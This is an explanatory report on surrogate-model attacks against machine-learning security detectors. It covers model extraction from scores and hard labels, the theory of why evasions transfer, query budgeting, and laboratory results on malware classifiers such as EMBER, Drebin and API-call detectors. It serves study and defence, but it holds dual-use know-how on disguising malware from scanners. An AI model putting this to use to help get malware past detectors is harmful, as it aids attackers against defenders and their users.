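# Surrogate models of security systems and the attacks rehearsed on them

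## What it means to copy a security system and rehearse against the copy

A surrogate model is a stand-in for a machine-learning system whose inner workings an attacker cannot see. In computer security, that system is usually a detector, such as a malware scanner, a spam filter or a program that monitors network traffic for intrusions. The attacker trains or obtains a surrogate that classifies inputs in roughly the same way, uses it to work out how to disguise a malicious file or message, and then sends the disguised version to the real detector, called the target. When an attack developed on the surrogate also succeeds on the target, researchers say it transfers.

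Attacks on learned filters are older than surrogates. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, NIST (2025), the US standards agency, traces them to work from 1988 and to 2004 studies of simple spam filters. In 2013 two research groups independently found an efficient way to fool neural networks and simpler models, but it required full access to the model under attack.

The best-known method for an attacker without that access came three years later, in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (Papernot, Jha and colleagues, 2016). Papernot and colleagues attacked an image classifier hosted by an online service called MetaMind. They could only send it images and see which label came back. They trained their own network on those labels, altered images until that network misclassified them, and sent the altered images to MetaMind's classifier, which misclassified 84.24% of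 them. The same approach produced misclassification rates of 96.19% and 88.94% against classifiers hosted by Amazon and Google. Papernot and colleagues mention malware detection as an area where such errors would matter, but they tested only pictures, and much of what follows depends on how a program file differs from a picture.

### From a file to a verdict

A detector built with machine learning receives a file as a set of numbers, called features. *EMBER2024* (Joyce, Zak and colleagues, 2025) provides data on more than 3.2 million files and a method for computing such features. For a Windows program, the method produces 2,568 numbers. Some record the file's size and how often each byte value occurs in it. Others record which of 76 strings or patterns appear, what its headers contain, what kind of digital signature it has and which errors a parser reports. These features all come from static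 scanning, which examines a file without running it.

A model trained on known malware and known harmless software then reduces the numbers to a single score. The detector labels a file "malicious" if its score is above a threshold the operator picks. Some detectors reveal the score, but many give only the verdict, which the literature calls a hard label.

Choosing the threshold for flagging a file means trading missed malware against false alarms. *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* (2026) cites figures for the first EMBER model, which was trained on files from 2017. With a threshold strict enough to keep the false positive rate (the share of harmless files flagged) below 0.1%, the model detected a little over 92.99% of the malware. With a looser threshold and a false positive rate just under 1%, it detected more than 98.2%. On a computer holding 200,000 harmless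 files, a 1% rate means 2,000 false alarms, and even 0.1% means 200. A vendor therefore has good reason to push the rate below 0.1% and accept more missed malware.

This helps the attacker, because a disguised file can look somewhat suspicious and still fall below the threshold, which the vendor has had to set high. According to NIST, security applications need very few false positives and very few false negatives, and trying to achieve both at once leaves a model more open to attack.

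Very low false positive rates are also hard to measure. *Leveraging Uncertainty for Improved Static Malware Detection Under Extreme False Positive Constraints*, a 2021 study of this problem, therefore used the two largest collections then available. One of them, EMBER2018, has a test set of 200,000 files, half of them harmless, so a false positive rate of 0.001% means that one harmless file is flagged as malware. An experiment with a few thousand harmless files cannot show that its detector runs at a threshold a vendor would accept, and a detector at the wrong threshold may be much easier or much harder to evade than a real one.

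A commercial scanner is also more than a single model. Joyce and colleagues explain that the roughly 70 antivirus products on VirusTotal, a service that runs a submitted file past all of them, use signatures of known threats and hand-written heuristics as well as machine learning. These products also miss malware that was never rehearsed on a surrogate. The EMBER2024 collection includes 6,315 malicious files that no product on the service flagged at first but at least five unrelated products flagged on a rescan 30 or more days later. So a file getting past a scanner on its first day is weak evidence of a clever attack, and a surrogate that imitates only the learned part of a product leaves out the signatures its vendor may add a week later.

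### The rehearsal and its attractions

A surrogate attack has four stages. The attacker first obtains or trains a surrogate of the target. Next, working entirely on their own machines, they modify malicious inputs until the surrogate passes them. They then check the modified inputs and finally use them on the target.

The second stage assumes that if the surrogates are close enough to the target, an input that fools them will probably fool it too, as MITRE's *Black-Box Transfer* explains. (MITRE is a US non-profit that maintains widely used catalogues of attack techniques.) The third stage is optional and carries some risk, since testing a disguised file on the live target gives the vendor a sample. But according to MITRE's *Verify Attack*, an attacker may need only a handful of queries, or none if they have an offline copy of the target, so defenders may find the test hard to notice.

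Surrogates appeal to attackers partly because they reduce the number of queries the target's operator can see. A query is one input submitted to see the target's answer. Papernot and colleagues remark that a large number of queries makes an attacker easy to detect. The reduction is less clear-cut when the attacker trains the surrogate on the target's answers, because getting those answers requires queries. Those queries can be ordinary files, though, and once the surrogate exists, the attacker can test further attempts on it without the operator seeing them. Testing on a local model is also fast, with no rate limit or login, and there are no usage fees.

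A more technical reason to build a surrogate is to get access to gradients. A gradient lists, for each number a model receives, how much the score would change if that number moved slightly. An attacker can use it to see which small changes would lower the score most, instead of trying them one by one. Computing a gradient requires the model's parameters, which the target's operator keeps private, but the attacker has the surrogate's parameters. The attacker can also choose a type of surrogate that has useful gradients even if the target, like many malware detectors, consists of decision trees and has no useful gradients.

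### Where the stand-in comes from

MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), a catalogue of techniques for attacking AI systems, calls a surrogate a "proxy"; Papernot and colleagues call it a "substitute". The *ATLAS* entry "Create Proxy AI Model" describes the purpose as simulating complete access to the target fully offline, and it divides the technique by where the model comes from.

The most direct source for a copy is the target's own answers. The attacker submits many inputs, records the verdicts or scores, and trains a model to reproduce them. This is called model extraction. What counts as a good copy depends on why someone wants it. *HODA* (2021), which proposes a way to detect extraction, distinguishes stealing from reconnaissance. A thief wants a model that gives correct answers, perhaps to avoid paying for the original, while someone preparing an attack wants one that gives the same answers as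 the target, including the wrong ones, because the attacker hopes to find the target's mistakes. NIST likewise describes extraction as something that is often a step toward another attack.

An attacker can also train a surrogate on similar data without contacting the target, because two detectors trained for the same job on the same sort of files tend to learn similar things. Published datasets make this easier. The last option is to use a ready-made public model, which requires no training. The EMBER2024 release supports both approaches, since Joyce and colleagues published trained classifiers along with the features and labels.

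In practice, attackers mix these sources. They may have the target label public files, or adjust a public model using a few of the target's answers. The source still matters for interpreting a result. If an attack developed on a public model gets past a commercial scanner, the two share a weakness, and hiding the scanner's answers would not have helped. Limiting those answers is a plausible defence if the attack succeeds only when developed on a surrogate trained on them.

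### Neighbouring methods

Three other ways of preparing an evasion resemble this one closely enough to cause confusion.

| Method | What the attacker works on | What the target's operator can see before the attack |
|---|---|---|
| White-box attack | The target, with its parameters known | Nothing, once the attacker holds the model |
| Query attack | The live target, through its answers | Every attempt |
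| Purchased copy | The product itself, on the attacker's machine | Little or nothing, if the copy stays offline |
| Surrogate attack | A different model that resembles the target | The queries used for training and checking, if any |

MITRE's *Full AI Model Access* defines white-box access as complete knowledge of the target's architecture and parameters. Researchers study this case mostly to learn how severe an attack could be. With black-box access, the attacker sees only the target's outputs. A surrogate attack lets a black-box attacker use white-box tools, but on a copy instead of the target itself. NIST also recognises gray-box attacks, in which the attacker has some useful knowledge, such as which features the target computes. Knowing the features matters a great deal in security, and many experiments assume the attacker knows them without drawing attention to the assumption.

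A query attack dispenses with the stand-in and adjusts the malicious input by testing it on the target again and again. Versions that see scores can estimate the gradient from small differences between answers; versions that see only hard labels feel their way along the boundary between the two verdicts. NIST reports that recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. That is modest for a program, but each query may be a half-finished piece of malware arriving at the vendor's door. (NIST's taxonomy says that Papernot and colleagues trained their surrogate on scores. Their own paper is explicit that they saw labels only.)

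An attacker who buys a security product can rehearse against the product itself instead of a surrogate, and some criminal services make this easier. *Static Malware Detection & Subterfuge* (2018) tested four commercial antivirus products directly, running them on the researchers' own files with the cloud features that could upload those files switched off. Such a test leaves out whatever the vendor runs on its own servers, and for that part a surrogate may be the only thing an attacker can rehearse on.

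### Agreement, evasion and transfer

Suppose a researcher gives 1,000 files, half of them malicious, to a target and to a surrogate. If the two systems return the same verdict on 940 files, their agreement is 94%.

The researcher now picks 200 malicious files that both models detect and modifies each one, testing the changes only against the surrogate. The surrogate misses 150 of the modified files. The researcher sends those 150 to the target, which misses 60. The evasion rate, the share of files the target first detected that it misses after modification, is 60 out of 200, or 30%. The transfer rate, the share of files missed by the surrogate that the target also misses, is 60 out of 150, or 40%. The success rate on the surrogate alone is 150 out of 200, or 75%. All three percentages come from the same experiment, and papers do not always make clear which one they are reporting.

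High agreement can mislead in another way. Suppose a mail filter flags 100 of 10,000 messages. A surrogate that passes every message agrees with the filter on 9,900 of them, or 99%, but is useless for rehearsal. Even when a surrogate does distinguish between good and bad files, a 94% agreement rate describes only ordinary files. The attacker cares about modified files, which lie near the boundary between the two verdicts or in odd regions that neither model's training data covered, and the two models may disagree there.

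### Numbers and working files

An image classifier receives pixel values. Changing those values still produces an image, so an attacker who has found a helpful change to the numbers has found the attack. When the input is a program, the classifier receives numbers that only summarize it, so the attacker must still make a program that matches the changed numbers. Researchers say the numbers belong to the feature space, and real files, emails and network traffic belong to the problem space.

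The calculation that turns a file into features generally cannot be reversed, a difficulty that *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (2019) calls the inverse feature-mapping problem. Two files with the same bytes in a different order have identical byte counts, so those counts alone do not determine a file. Other lists of numbers correspond to no file at all. For example, EMBER's features include both the frequency of each byte value and the file's entropy, which measures how evenly the byte values are distributed and can be calculated from those frequencies. An attack that fools the model by changing one and not the other has produced a list of features that no file can have.

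An input must also work, not just exist. A modified program must still run and do its harm, a phishing email must still persuade its reader, and malicious traffic must still reach the server that controls the malware. So the attacker has to search among real, working inputs, using the surrogate's score or gradient as a rough guide, and a change to one feature usually changes others too. *Adversarial Attacks against Windows PE Malware Detection* (2021), a survey of the field, treats this as the basic difference between attacks on images and attacks on malware detectors. An experiment that alters only feature values, without building a file, measures how sensitive a model is but does not show that anyone could get malware past it.

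The features the target uses may also be secret. If a surrogate extracts different features from the same file, different changes will work against it, so it matters whether the researchers gave it the target's feature list.

### What would count as working

The high success rates of 2016 do not show whether the method works against security products in use. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) defines a coarse scale for the evidence behind a technique. A technique is Feasible if it has worked in research, Demonstrated if it has worked in a security exercise or on a realistic system, and Realized if a real attacker has used it in an incident. In the July 2026 edition of ATLAS, MITRE rates creating a surrogate as Demonstrated, whether the attacker trains it on the target's answers or on similar material, and using a ready-made public model as only Feasible.

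That gap could mean that criminals do not bother to rehearse, or that they do and nobody sees it. The rehearsal happens on their own machines, and to the victim, a successful evasion looks like any other malware the scanner missed.

The other kinds of evidence also have limits. A theorem can establish how many answers are needed to copy an idealised detector, but no vendor sells such a detector. Laboratory experiments let researchers vary one thing at a time, but usually on a bare model without the signatures and updates that surround it in a product. Tests on commercial products include those layers, but without the vendor's help researchers often cannot tell which layer caught a file or let it through. A security exercise can prove that a skilled team got past a particular system on a particular day. Only records of real attacks can show whether an ordinary attacker would take that route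 when they could buy a copy of the product or use simpler disguises.

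## Theory: what answers reveal about a detector, and why attacks carry over

*Adversarial Learning* (Lowd and Meek, 2005), an early mathematical account of learning about a detector from its answers, asked how many queries a spammer needs to get a message past a filter that answers only "spam" or "not spam". Earlier work had assumed that the attacker knew the filter completely, which Lowd and Meek considered unrealistic. Their attacker starts with one message the filter flags and one it passes, knows which features the filter computes, and can submit any combination of feature values. Changes can make the message less useful to the spammer, as when a sales pitch loses the product's name. Lowd and Meek counted a type of filter as beatable if the attacker can always find the passing message that loses the least usefulness, or one nearly as good, without the number of queries becoming unmanageable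 as the number of features grows.

### What verdicts reveal

Most of Lowd and Meek's results concern linear classifiers, which multiply each feature by a weight, add up the products and flag the input if the total exceeds a threshold. If the features can take any value, an attacker can find a point on the boundary between the two verdicts and measure how far each feature has to move from there to change the verdict. The shorter the move, the larger the feature's weight. Lowd and Meek proved that an attacker can estimate every weight this way, as precisely as they like, with a manageable number of queries. The best way to evade detection is then to change only the feature whose weight is largest relative to how much each unit of change hurts the attacker.

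Words in an email are either present or absent, so a spammer cannot change them by small amounts. For yes-or-no features like these, Lowd and Meek showed that working out whether a given feature ever affects the verdict is NP-complete, which means that no known method solves it efficiently in every case. Evading the filter can still be much easier than copying it. If every change counts equally, an efficient method can find a version of the email that gets past the filter with at most twice the smallest possible number of changes.

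Some filters resist even this. Lowd and Meek describe one that flags all but two combinations of features. With 30 yes-or-no features there are more than a billion combinations, and an attacker who has one passing message can find the other only by trying combinations until one passes.

Lowd and Meek also tried their method on two linear filters trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages. The simulated spammer could add or remove words from a list. In 16.3% of runs against one filter and 27.6% against the other, the spammer never found a first word that mattered. In the remaining runs, the typical disguise needed at most 17% more changes than the best possible one, and the worst needed 50% more. The median number of queries ranged from 9,000 to 261,000, depending on the filter and the word list. That is a lot of test emails, but they had designed the method to be easy to analyse and expected that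 knowledge of spam would cut the number considerably.

### What scores add

Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, studied online services that returned a score along with each verdict. Their simplest target was logistic regression, a linear classifier that converts its weighted total into a probability. With d features, it computes

z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d + b

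p = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

where the w's are the weights, b is a constant and p is the reported probability. Rearranging the second line gives ln(p / (1 − p)) = z. The left side is the log-odds, which anyone who sees p can calculate, and the right side contains d + 1 unknowns: the d weights and the constant. Each scored query therefore supplies one linear equation. After d + 1 queries the attacker can solve for the whole model, as long as none of the equations follows from the others.

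Suppose a detector computes log-odds as a weighted sum of two features, x and y, plus a constant. The attacker submits the points (0,0), (1,0) and (0,1) and receives probabilities of about 27%, 73% and 50%, which correspond to log-odds of −1, 1 and 0. At (0,0) both features are zero, so the constant is −1. Moving from there to (1,0) raises the log-odds by 2, so x has a weight of 2. Moving from (0,0) to (0,1) raises them by 1, so y has a weight of 1. The detector computes 2x + y − 1 and flags any point where the result is above zero, and the attacker has copied it exactly with three queries.

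Tramèr and colleagues copied logistic models trained on a range of public datasets this way. The attack needed 41 queries on average and 113 at most, and the copies gave the same verdict as the originals on every input tested. Copying a logistic model that used the 2,568 features of EMBER2024 would take 2,569 queries. Ordinary files could supply the equations if their features varied enough, but the attacker would have to know exactly how the detector computes those features, and the detector would have to report precise scores.

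More complicated models take more queries. For neural networks with one layer of 20 hidden units, Tramèr and colleagues needed 5,410 queries on average for more than 99.9% agreement. Decision trees required a different approach, because a tree's score depends only on which of its end points, or leaves, an input reaches. The researchers used the score to identify the leaf and varied the features to see where the score changed. For a spam-detection tree with 219 leaves, a version of the attack that could leave some features blank reached 99.7% agreement on test inputs after 21,808 queries. Many malware detectors combine many trees, and Tramèr and colleagues suspected that such combinations would be harder to copy, but they did not test any.

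### Why hard labels reveal less

Without scores, the attacker would have learned from the three queries in the example only that the detector flags (1,0) and passes the other two points. Countless lines divide the points that way, so locating the real boundary takes more queries. Along the x-axis the verdict changes at 0.5. Each well-chosen query halves the stretch where the change could be, so ten queries narrow a stretch of length 1 to about 0.001. Another ten or so locate the crossing on the y-axis, at 1. The two crossings determine the line, but finding them takes some 20 queries instead of three. The attacker still does not know the scores, since a detector that computes 4x + 2y − 2 gives the same verdicts.

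A verdict with two possible values carries at most one bit of information. A probability reported to five decimal places can take about 100,000 values, so it can carry nearly 17 bits. When Tramèr and colleagues removed the probabilities from the output of their two-class logistic models, Lowd and Meek's method needed about 2,050 queries on average, some 50 times as many as solving equations based on the probabilities.

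A verdict carries less than one bit if the attacker could have guessed it. Suppose the attacker has narrowed the example detector's boundary down to a few candidate lines near the true one. The point (5,5) is on the flagged side of all of them, so submitting it teaches the attacker nothing. A point between the candidate lines is more useful, because it is on the flagged side of only some of them, and the answer shows which ones to eliminate. In active learning, the attacker applies this idea systematically by training a rough surrogate on a first batch of answers, submitting new inputs about which the surrogate is least certain, and retraining. With this method, Tramèr and colleagues needed 827 queries on average to match the linear models on more than 99% of tested inputs.

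Choosing queries gave little benefit over random queries against small neural networks, and 99.16% agreement on test inputs took 108,200 queries per model. The most informative inputs are also borderline ones, and a run of borderline files might look odd to a security product's operator, although there are theoretical limits on how reliably anyone can detect extraction.

Attackers can also save queries by collecting similar data without labels. In *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019) copied a classifier of house-number photographs with a training method that also learns from unlabelled images. After 250 queries, the copy agreed with the target on 96.38% of test images, while ordinary training reached 94.71% after 4,000. The setting favoured the attacker, who had all the target's training images and lacked only their labels.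 A query count therefore means little unless one knows what data the attacker already had.

### Copying accuracy and copying errors

A thief wants an accurate copy, while an attacker wants one that matches the target, including its mistakes. Jagielski and colleagues call this match "fidelity"; this report calls it agreement. If the target makes mistakes, a surrogate can't have both perfect accuracy and perfect agreement. Jagielski and colleagues argue that more attacks carry over from a copy with high agreement.

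However, two detectors can agree on most inputs simply because both are accurate. Suppose two malware detectors, developed separately, are each 97% accurate, so each is wrong on 3% of inputs. With only two possible verdicts, they disagree only when exactly one is wrong, which can happen on at most 3% + 3% = 6% of inputs. They therefore agree on at least 94%, even if they have no mistakes in common. If their mistakes were statistically independent, agreement would be 0.97² + 0.03², or about 94.2%.

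A surrogate that agrees with a 97%-accurate target on 94% of files may have learned nothing specific to that target. A fairer test would compare the surrogate with a model trained on similar data without querying the target, or measure agreement only on the files the target gets wrong, though few attackers know which files those are.

How often a copy agrees with its target also depends on the files used to test them. Jagielski and colleagues trained a target on small pictures of clothing, then repeatedly trained copies on its labels, changing only the random choices made during training. Agreement was 93.4% on ordinary test pictures, 60.2% on random noise, and 67.1% on pictures altered to fool the target, which are the closest thing in the experiment to an attacker's disguised files. Agreement on the altered pictures reached only 73.6% even when a copy used the same random starting values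 and the same order of training examples as the target.

Jagielski and colleagues also proved that some neural networks are practically impossible to copy exactly from their answers. They constructed networks of 3k units that return zero everywhere except in one tiny region. If each feature can take p values, finding that region can require on the order of pᵏ queries, which is more than four billion for 256 values and k = 4. This is a worst case, and ordinary trained networks may be much easier to copy. They also recovered the weights of networks with one hidden layer without training a copy, but the method needs the raw outputs to about 16 digits and complete freedom to choose the inputs. A malware scanner that returns only "malicious" or "benign" meets neither requirement.

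### From a copy to an attack

An attacker doesn't need an exact copy of a detector if inputs altered to evade a rough copy also evade the target. The idea goes back at least to *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017), which first appeared at a conference in 2013. The paper studied detectors of malicious PDF files. In its "limited knowledge" scenario, the attacker knows the features and the type of model but not its parameters or training data. The attacker gathers similar files, trains a surrogate on them and searches for changes that minimise the surrogate's score while keeping the file close to the original. Biggio and colleagues recommended labelling the gathered files with the target's own verdicts where possible, which would now count as model extraction.

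Biggio and colleagues made two further points that later theory kept. The first is that a disguise should go well past the surrogate's boundary, to where the surrogate misclassifies it with high confidence, because a slight change of threshold would catch a disguise that only just crosses. The second is that following the gradient can lead into regions with no training data, where a low score from the surrogate is no evidence about the target. They therefore added a term to the search that rewards resemblance to known harmless files, which required more changes. According to *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)*, which summarises the experiments, a surrogate dataset one fifth the size of the target's training data was enough for highly successful attacks, some with as few as five modifications.

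Papernot and colleagues' 2016 attack on MetaMind's image classifier dropped the assumption that the attacker knows the type of model. As Tramèr and colleagues point out, it aimed for a surrogate that agreed with the target only about 80% of the time, which kept the number of queries down. Most of the altered images still fooled the target, so agreement on ordinary inputs does not determine whether an attack transfers.

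A surrogate can also supply the gradients that decision trees lack, because a tree's score stays flat and then jumps. *Towards Adversarial Malware Detection* (2018), a survey of attacks on PDF malware detectors, recommends rehearsing attacks on a surrogate whose score changes smoothly and then testing the results on the target.

### Three factors in transfer

The most useful explanation for security purposes comes from Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2019), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*. They start with the target's loss, a number that grows as the model becomes more wrong about an input. For a malicious file, the loss can simply be the detector's score with a minus sign in front, so evading the detector means raising the loss. Let t be the gradient of the target's loss at that file and s the gradient of the surrogate's. The attacker knows only s and moves the file a distance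 ε in that direction. If the target's loss is close to a straight line over that distance, it rises by

Δ = ε × (s · t) / ‖s‖

where s · t multiplies the matching entries of the two gradients and adds the products, and ‖s‖ is the length of s. Demontis and colleagues separate the result into two factors:

S = ‖t‖

R = (s · t) / (‖s‖ ‖t‖)

so that Δ = ε × S × R. S is the size of the target's gradient, which measures how sensitive the target is to small changes. No choice of surrogate affects it. R is gradient alignment, the cosine of the angle between the surrogate's gradient and the target's. It equals 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles, and a negative value means that the attacker's changes make the file look worse to the target.

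The two-feature detector shows how much alignment matters. It computes the log-odds as 2x + y − 1, so its gradient has length √5 ≈ 2.24. The point (1,1) has log-odds of 2, which the attacker has to reduce to zero. Moving in the best direction, this takes 2 / 2.24 ≈ 0.89 units. A surrogate with weights (1,2) gives a slightly wrong direction, and one with weights (−1,3) gives a very wrong one.

| Weights the attacker follows | Alignment R | Distance to the target's boundary | Where the attack arrives |
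|---|---|---|---|
| (2,1), the target's own | 1 | 0.89 | (0.2, 0.6) |
| (1,2) | 0.80 | 1.12 | (0.5, 0) |
| (−1,3) | 0.14 | 6.32 | (3, −5) |

The surrogate with weights (1,2) gives y too much weight, but lowering y does help, so the attacker has to change the file only a quarter more than necessary. With weights (−1,3), the attacker increases x, believing this makes the file look harmless, but the target treats a higher x as more suspicious, so most of the effort is wasted.

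Both surrogates could still agree perfectly with the target on ordinary files. Suppose that x and y are always equal in such files. The target then flags a file when x is above 1/3. So does a surrogate that computes x + 2y − 1, and so does one that computes −x + 3y − 2/3. The three differ only when someone changes one feature without the other, as an attacker does. On the last surrogate, the attack would appear to succeed after 0.42 units, at a point the real detector still flags. On the surrogate with weights (1,2), it would also appear to succeed too early, after 0.89 units instead of 1.12, which is a good reason to follow Biggio and colleagues' advice and go past the surrogate's boundary.

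The third factor concerns how the attacker finds the disguise in the first place. A complicated surrogate may have a jagged loss with many small peaks, some of them accidents of its training data. If the attacker settles on one of those peaks, there may be nothing at the same place in the target. Demontis and colleagues measure this by imagining that the attacker trains the surrogate many times, on different samples of the same kind of data, and records its loss L on the same disguised file each time:

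V = average of L² − (average of L)²

V is the variance of the surrogate's loss. A high V means that the disguise depends on which files happened to be in the sample. Simpler surrogates tend to have a lower V. Researchers usually obtain them through regularisation, a training penalty that discourages a model from fitting every detail of its data. Regularising the target also makes sense for the defender because it reduces S.

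Multiplying every weight in the example by ten would make S ten times as large without changing any verdict, so Demontis and colleagues compare S and V only between models that use the same learning algorithm. Scaling the weights does not change R, but an attacker cannot calculate R because that requires the target's gradient.

### Tests on digits and Android apps

Demontis and colleagues tested these predictions without any queries to the target. They trained the target and surrogate on separate samples of the same dataset and assumed the attacker knew the features. On handwritten digits, simpler surrogates produced more transferable attacks, and surrogates trained on a fifth as much data did about as well. Alignment correlated at 0.91, across pairs of models, with how close a surrogate attack came to a white-box attack.

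Their Android experiment tests something closer to a real detector. It used the Drebin collection of about 120,000 harmless and 5,000 malicious apps. Each app is described by yes-or-no features, such as whether it requests a particular permission or contains a suspicious web address. They kept the 5,000 most informative features, trained ten kinds of surrogate and twelve kinds of target, and set each target to a false positive rate of 0.5%. They then modified 1,000 malicious apps by adding up to 30 features to each. They did not let the attack remove features, which was a rough way to keep the malware working.

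With five added features, the targets missed between 14% and 23% of the malware on average, depending on the surrogate. With 30, they missed between 25% and 64%. These figures include the 5% to 13% of malware that the targets missed before any modification, so they are not strictly evasion rates. Simpler surrogates again did better. With 30 added features, the targets missed 62% on average when the surrogate was a strongly regularised linear model, and 43% when it was a weakly regularised one. A plain logistic surrogate got 92% of the modified malware past one of the neural networks, so the attacker does not always need a model as sophisticated as the target.

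The exception was random forests, which are collections of decision trees that vote. Whichever surrogate was used, at most 15% of the malware evaded them, even with 30 added features, compared with 5% of unmodified malware. On the digits, tiny changes had easily fooled the same type of model. Demontis and colleagues attribute the difference to the kind of change allowed. Altering nearly every pixel a little is likely to affect every tree, whereas adding a few features to an app leaves many trees unaffected. The explanation is plausible and matters for malware detection, where trees are common, but it applies to attackers who can add only a few features.

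Alignment predicted the relative success of surrogate attacks less well on Android apps (correlation 0.69) than on digits (0.91). One likely reason is that an app feature is either present or absent, so an attack moves in whole steps, which makes the straight-line approximation behind the formula less accurate. The experiment changed lists of features and did not build new apps. A false positive rate of 0.5% is too high for a commercial detector, which would need a stricter threshold for flagging files and so might be easier to evade.

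### Why several surrogates can be better than one

An attacker who cannot measure alignment can still make an attack more likely to carry over by combining surrogates. In the earlier example, the target has weights (2,1) and the surrogate has weights (1,2). Suppose a second surrogate has weights (3,0), giving y no weight. The two surrogates' average is (2,1), the same as the target, because their errors are equal and opposite. Real errors seldom cancel exactly, but if the errors of n surrogates are independent, the random part of the average error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n.

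Averaging does not reduce errors that all the surrogates share. Ten models trained on the same public malware collection may all have learned the same quirk of that collection, and averaging them would preserve it. Averaging a good surrogate with a bad one can also give a worse result than using the good one alone. The average of (1,2) and (−1,3) gives a direction that needs 2 units to reach the target's boundary, compared with 1.12 for the good surrogate alone and 6.32 for the bad one. An ensemble therefore protects an attacker who does not know which surrogate to trust. Researchers have measured the gain from ensembles on Gmail's file-type classifier. Demontis and colleagues note that a single strongly regularised surrogate has a similar smoothing effect and takes less computation.

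### Dividing a limited number of queries

When queries are limited, the more an attacker uses to train a surrogate, the fewer remain for trying out disguises. Under a hypothetical limit of 1,000 queries, using 100 for training and succeeding in 20% of the remaining attempts would give 180 successes. Using 400 for training might raise the success rate to 45%, giving 270 successes. Using 800 might raise it to 50% but would leave only 200 attempts, giving 100 successes. The best division depends on how quickly the surrogate improves, which nobody knows in advance.

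In *AMEBA* (Calzavara, Cazzaro and Lucchese, 2021), the attacker chooses before each query whether to train the surrogate or attack the target. The paper treats this choice as a multi-armed bandit problem, named after a gambler choosing between slot machines with unknown odds. An attack succeeds if the target misclassifies the disguised input. A training query counts as a success if the surrogate becomes better at predicting the verdicts collected so far. The method tallies successes and failures for both options, draws a plausible success rate for each from its tally, and takes the option with the higher draw. With few results early on, the method may choose either option. Later, as training queries stop improving the surrogate, it attacks more often.

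On public datasets, the method did about as well in the worst case as an attacker who knew the best moment to stop training, and in the best case it produced many evasions that such an attacker could not. Its mathematics assumes that each option's success rate stays constant, but the rates change as training changes the surrogate. Calzavara and colleagues acknowledge this and rely on the experimental results.

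Their attacker wants as many evasions as possible, and a failed attempt counts no more than a training query. That fits someone who pays a fee per prediction. But a criminal may need only one working file, and a failed attempt may give the vendor a sample of it. Such an attacker has reason to use more queries for training than the method recommends, or to train on similar data and not query the target at all.

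### What the theory leaves out

All these results describe points and lines, but the attacker has to deliver a working file. The formula for transfer allows movement in any direction. If x and y in the example were counts of something in a program, they could not go below zero, and the attack that ended at (3, −5) would be impossible. If the malware also needed the things counted by x, the attacker could change only y. Lowering y from 1 to 0 reduces the log-odds from 2 to 1, so the detector still flags the file. Good alignment therefore does not help if the attacker cannot move in the useful directions. Biggio and colleagues recognised this in their PDF experiments, where removing content was not feasible and adding it could change several features at once. Demontis and colleagues limited their attack to additions.

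The attackers in these models usually also know which features the detector uses, although a scanner's vendor can keep them secret. Lowd and Meek left open the question of when an attacker could infer the features. Demontis and colleagues call their attacks black-box but assume that the attacker knows the features.

Commercial products add hand-written rules and signatures to their models. A signature that matches one family of malware resembles the networks that Jagielski and colleagues proved hard to copy, since it affects only a tiny share of possible files. If a surrogate is trained on a few thousand answers, they will probably include none that the signature affected. The signature also has no useful gradient, so changing a file to lower the model's score may not stop the signature from matching. An attacker who sees only the product's final verdict cannot tell whether it came from the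 model or a rule, and may train the surrogate on a mixture of both.

Detectors also change while the attacker is studying them. Lowd and Meek asked whether knowledge that defeats a filter today would still help tomorrow, but did not answer. *Attacking Machine Learning models as part of a cyber kill chain* (2017) gives daily retuning as a reason not to aim for a perfect copy. Suppose the vendor in the example changes 2x + y − 1 to 2x + y − 0.8. The disguise at (0.2, 0.6) was exactly on the old boundary, so the new detector flags it. If the attacker had moved 1.01 units instead of 0.89, to (0.1, 0.55), the disguise would still pass. This margin protects against small adjustments to the detector, but not against a new feature or a signature written for the file itself.

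## Laboratory experiments on research malware classifiers

Most of the evidence on surrogate attacks against malware detectors comes from experiments in which the researchers control both the surrogate and the target. The target is a published classifier or one they train on a public dataset. They train the surrogate on less or different data, often using the target's outputs as labels, then measure how often samples modified to evade the surrogate also evade the target. This design lets them change one condition at a time, such as the surrogate's training data, and measure its effect.

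Many of the target classifiers come with one of two datasets. The 2018 edition of EMBER covers a million Windows programs, and SOREL-20M, released in 2020, covers 20 million. Both describe each program with the same 2,381 features and include trained classifiers (Rigaki and Garcia, 2023, *The Power of MEME*). EMBER's is a gradient-boosted model, which adds up the outputs of many small decision trees. SOREL-20M has a gradient-boosted model and a neural network. EMBER contains only the features, so researchers who want to modify real programs have to get them elsewhere.

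### Early substitutes

Hu and Tan (2017), in *Generating Adversarial Malware Examples for Black-Box Attacks Based on GAN*, described each program by 160 yes-or-no features, each recording whether the program calls a particular operating system function (an API call). They trained two neural networks together. A generator chose features to add to a piece of malware, and a "substitute detector" learned to imitate the target classifier from the labels it gave the modified malware. The generator then adjusted its choices to lower the substitute's score.

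The six targets detected between 92% and 96% of unmodified test malware and at most 0.2% after the attack. When the attacker and the target trained on separate programs, the targets still detected at most 2.1% after the attack. But Hu and Tan altered lists of features and built no programs. They also queried the target constantly. For one target, the detection rate settled near zero after about 40 passes through some 32,000 malicious programs, or more than a million queries.

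In *Generic Black-Box End-to-End Attack*, Rosenberg, Shabtai and colleagues (2017) tested a more realistic attack on classifiers that judge a program by the sequence of API calls it makes in a sandbox, an isolated test environment. They could find no commercial product of this kind to test, so they trained 14 classifiers of their own. To train the surrogate, they needed the target's verdicts on only 2,240 samples, which consisted of 70 real ones and synthetic variants of them. The attack succeeded on 93% to 100% of malware against the neural networks and a random forest, and on about 70% against three other types of model. Against one neural network, the attack succeeded 96% of the time, compared with 50% for adding random calls.

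Rosenberg and colleagues ran all 18,000 modified programs again and found that each still made its original calls in the original order. A modified copy of the WannaCry ransomware still encrypted files. They used the surrogate to choose which calls to add, but checked the target's verdict as they added them and stopped once it changed. The attack also relied on the target using one kind of evidence. Against a classifier that looked at text strings in the file as well as API calls, changing only the calls succeeded 46% of the time. Changing both the calls and the strings raised this to 82%.

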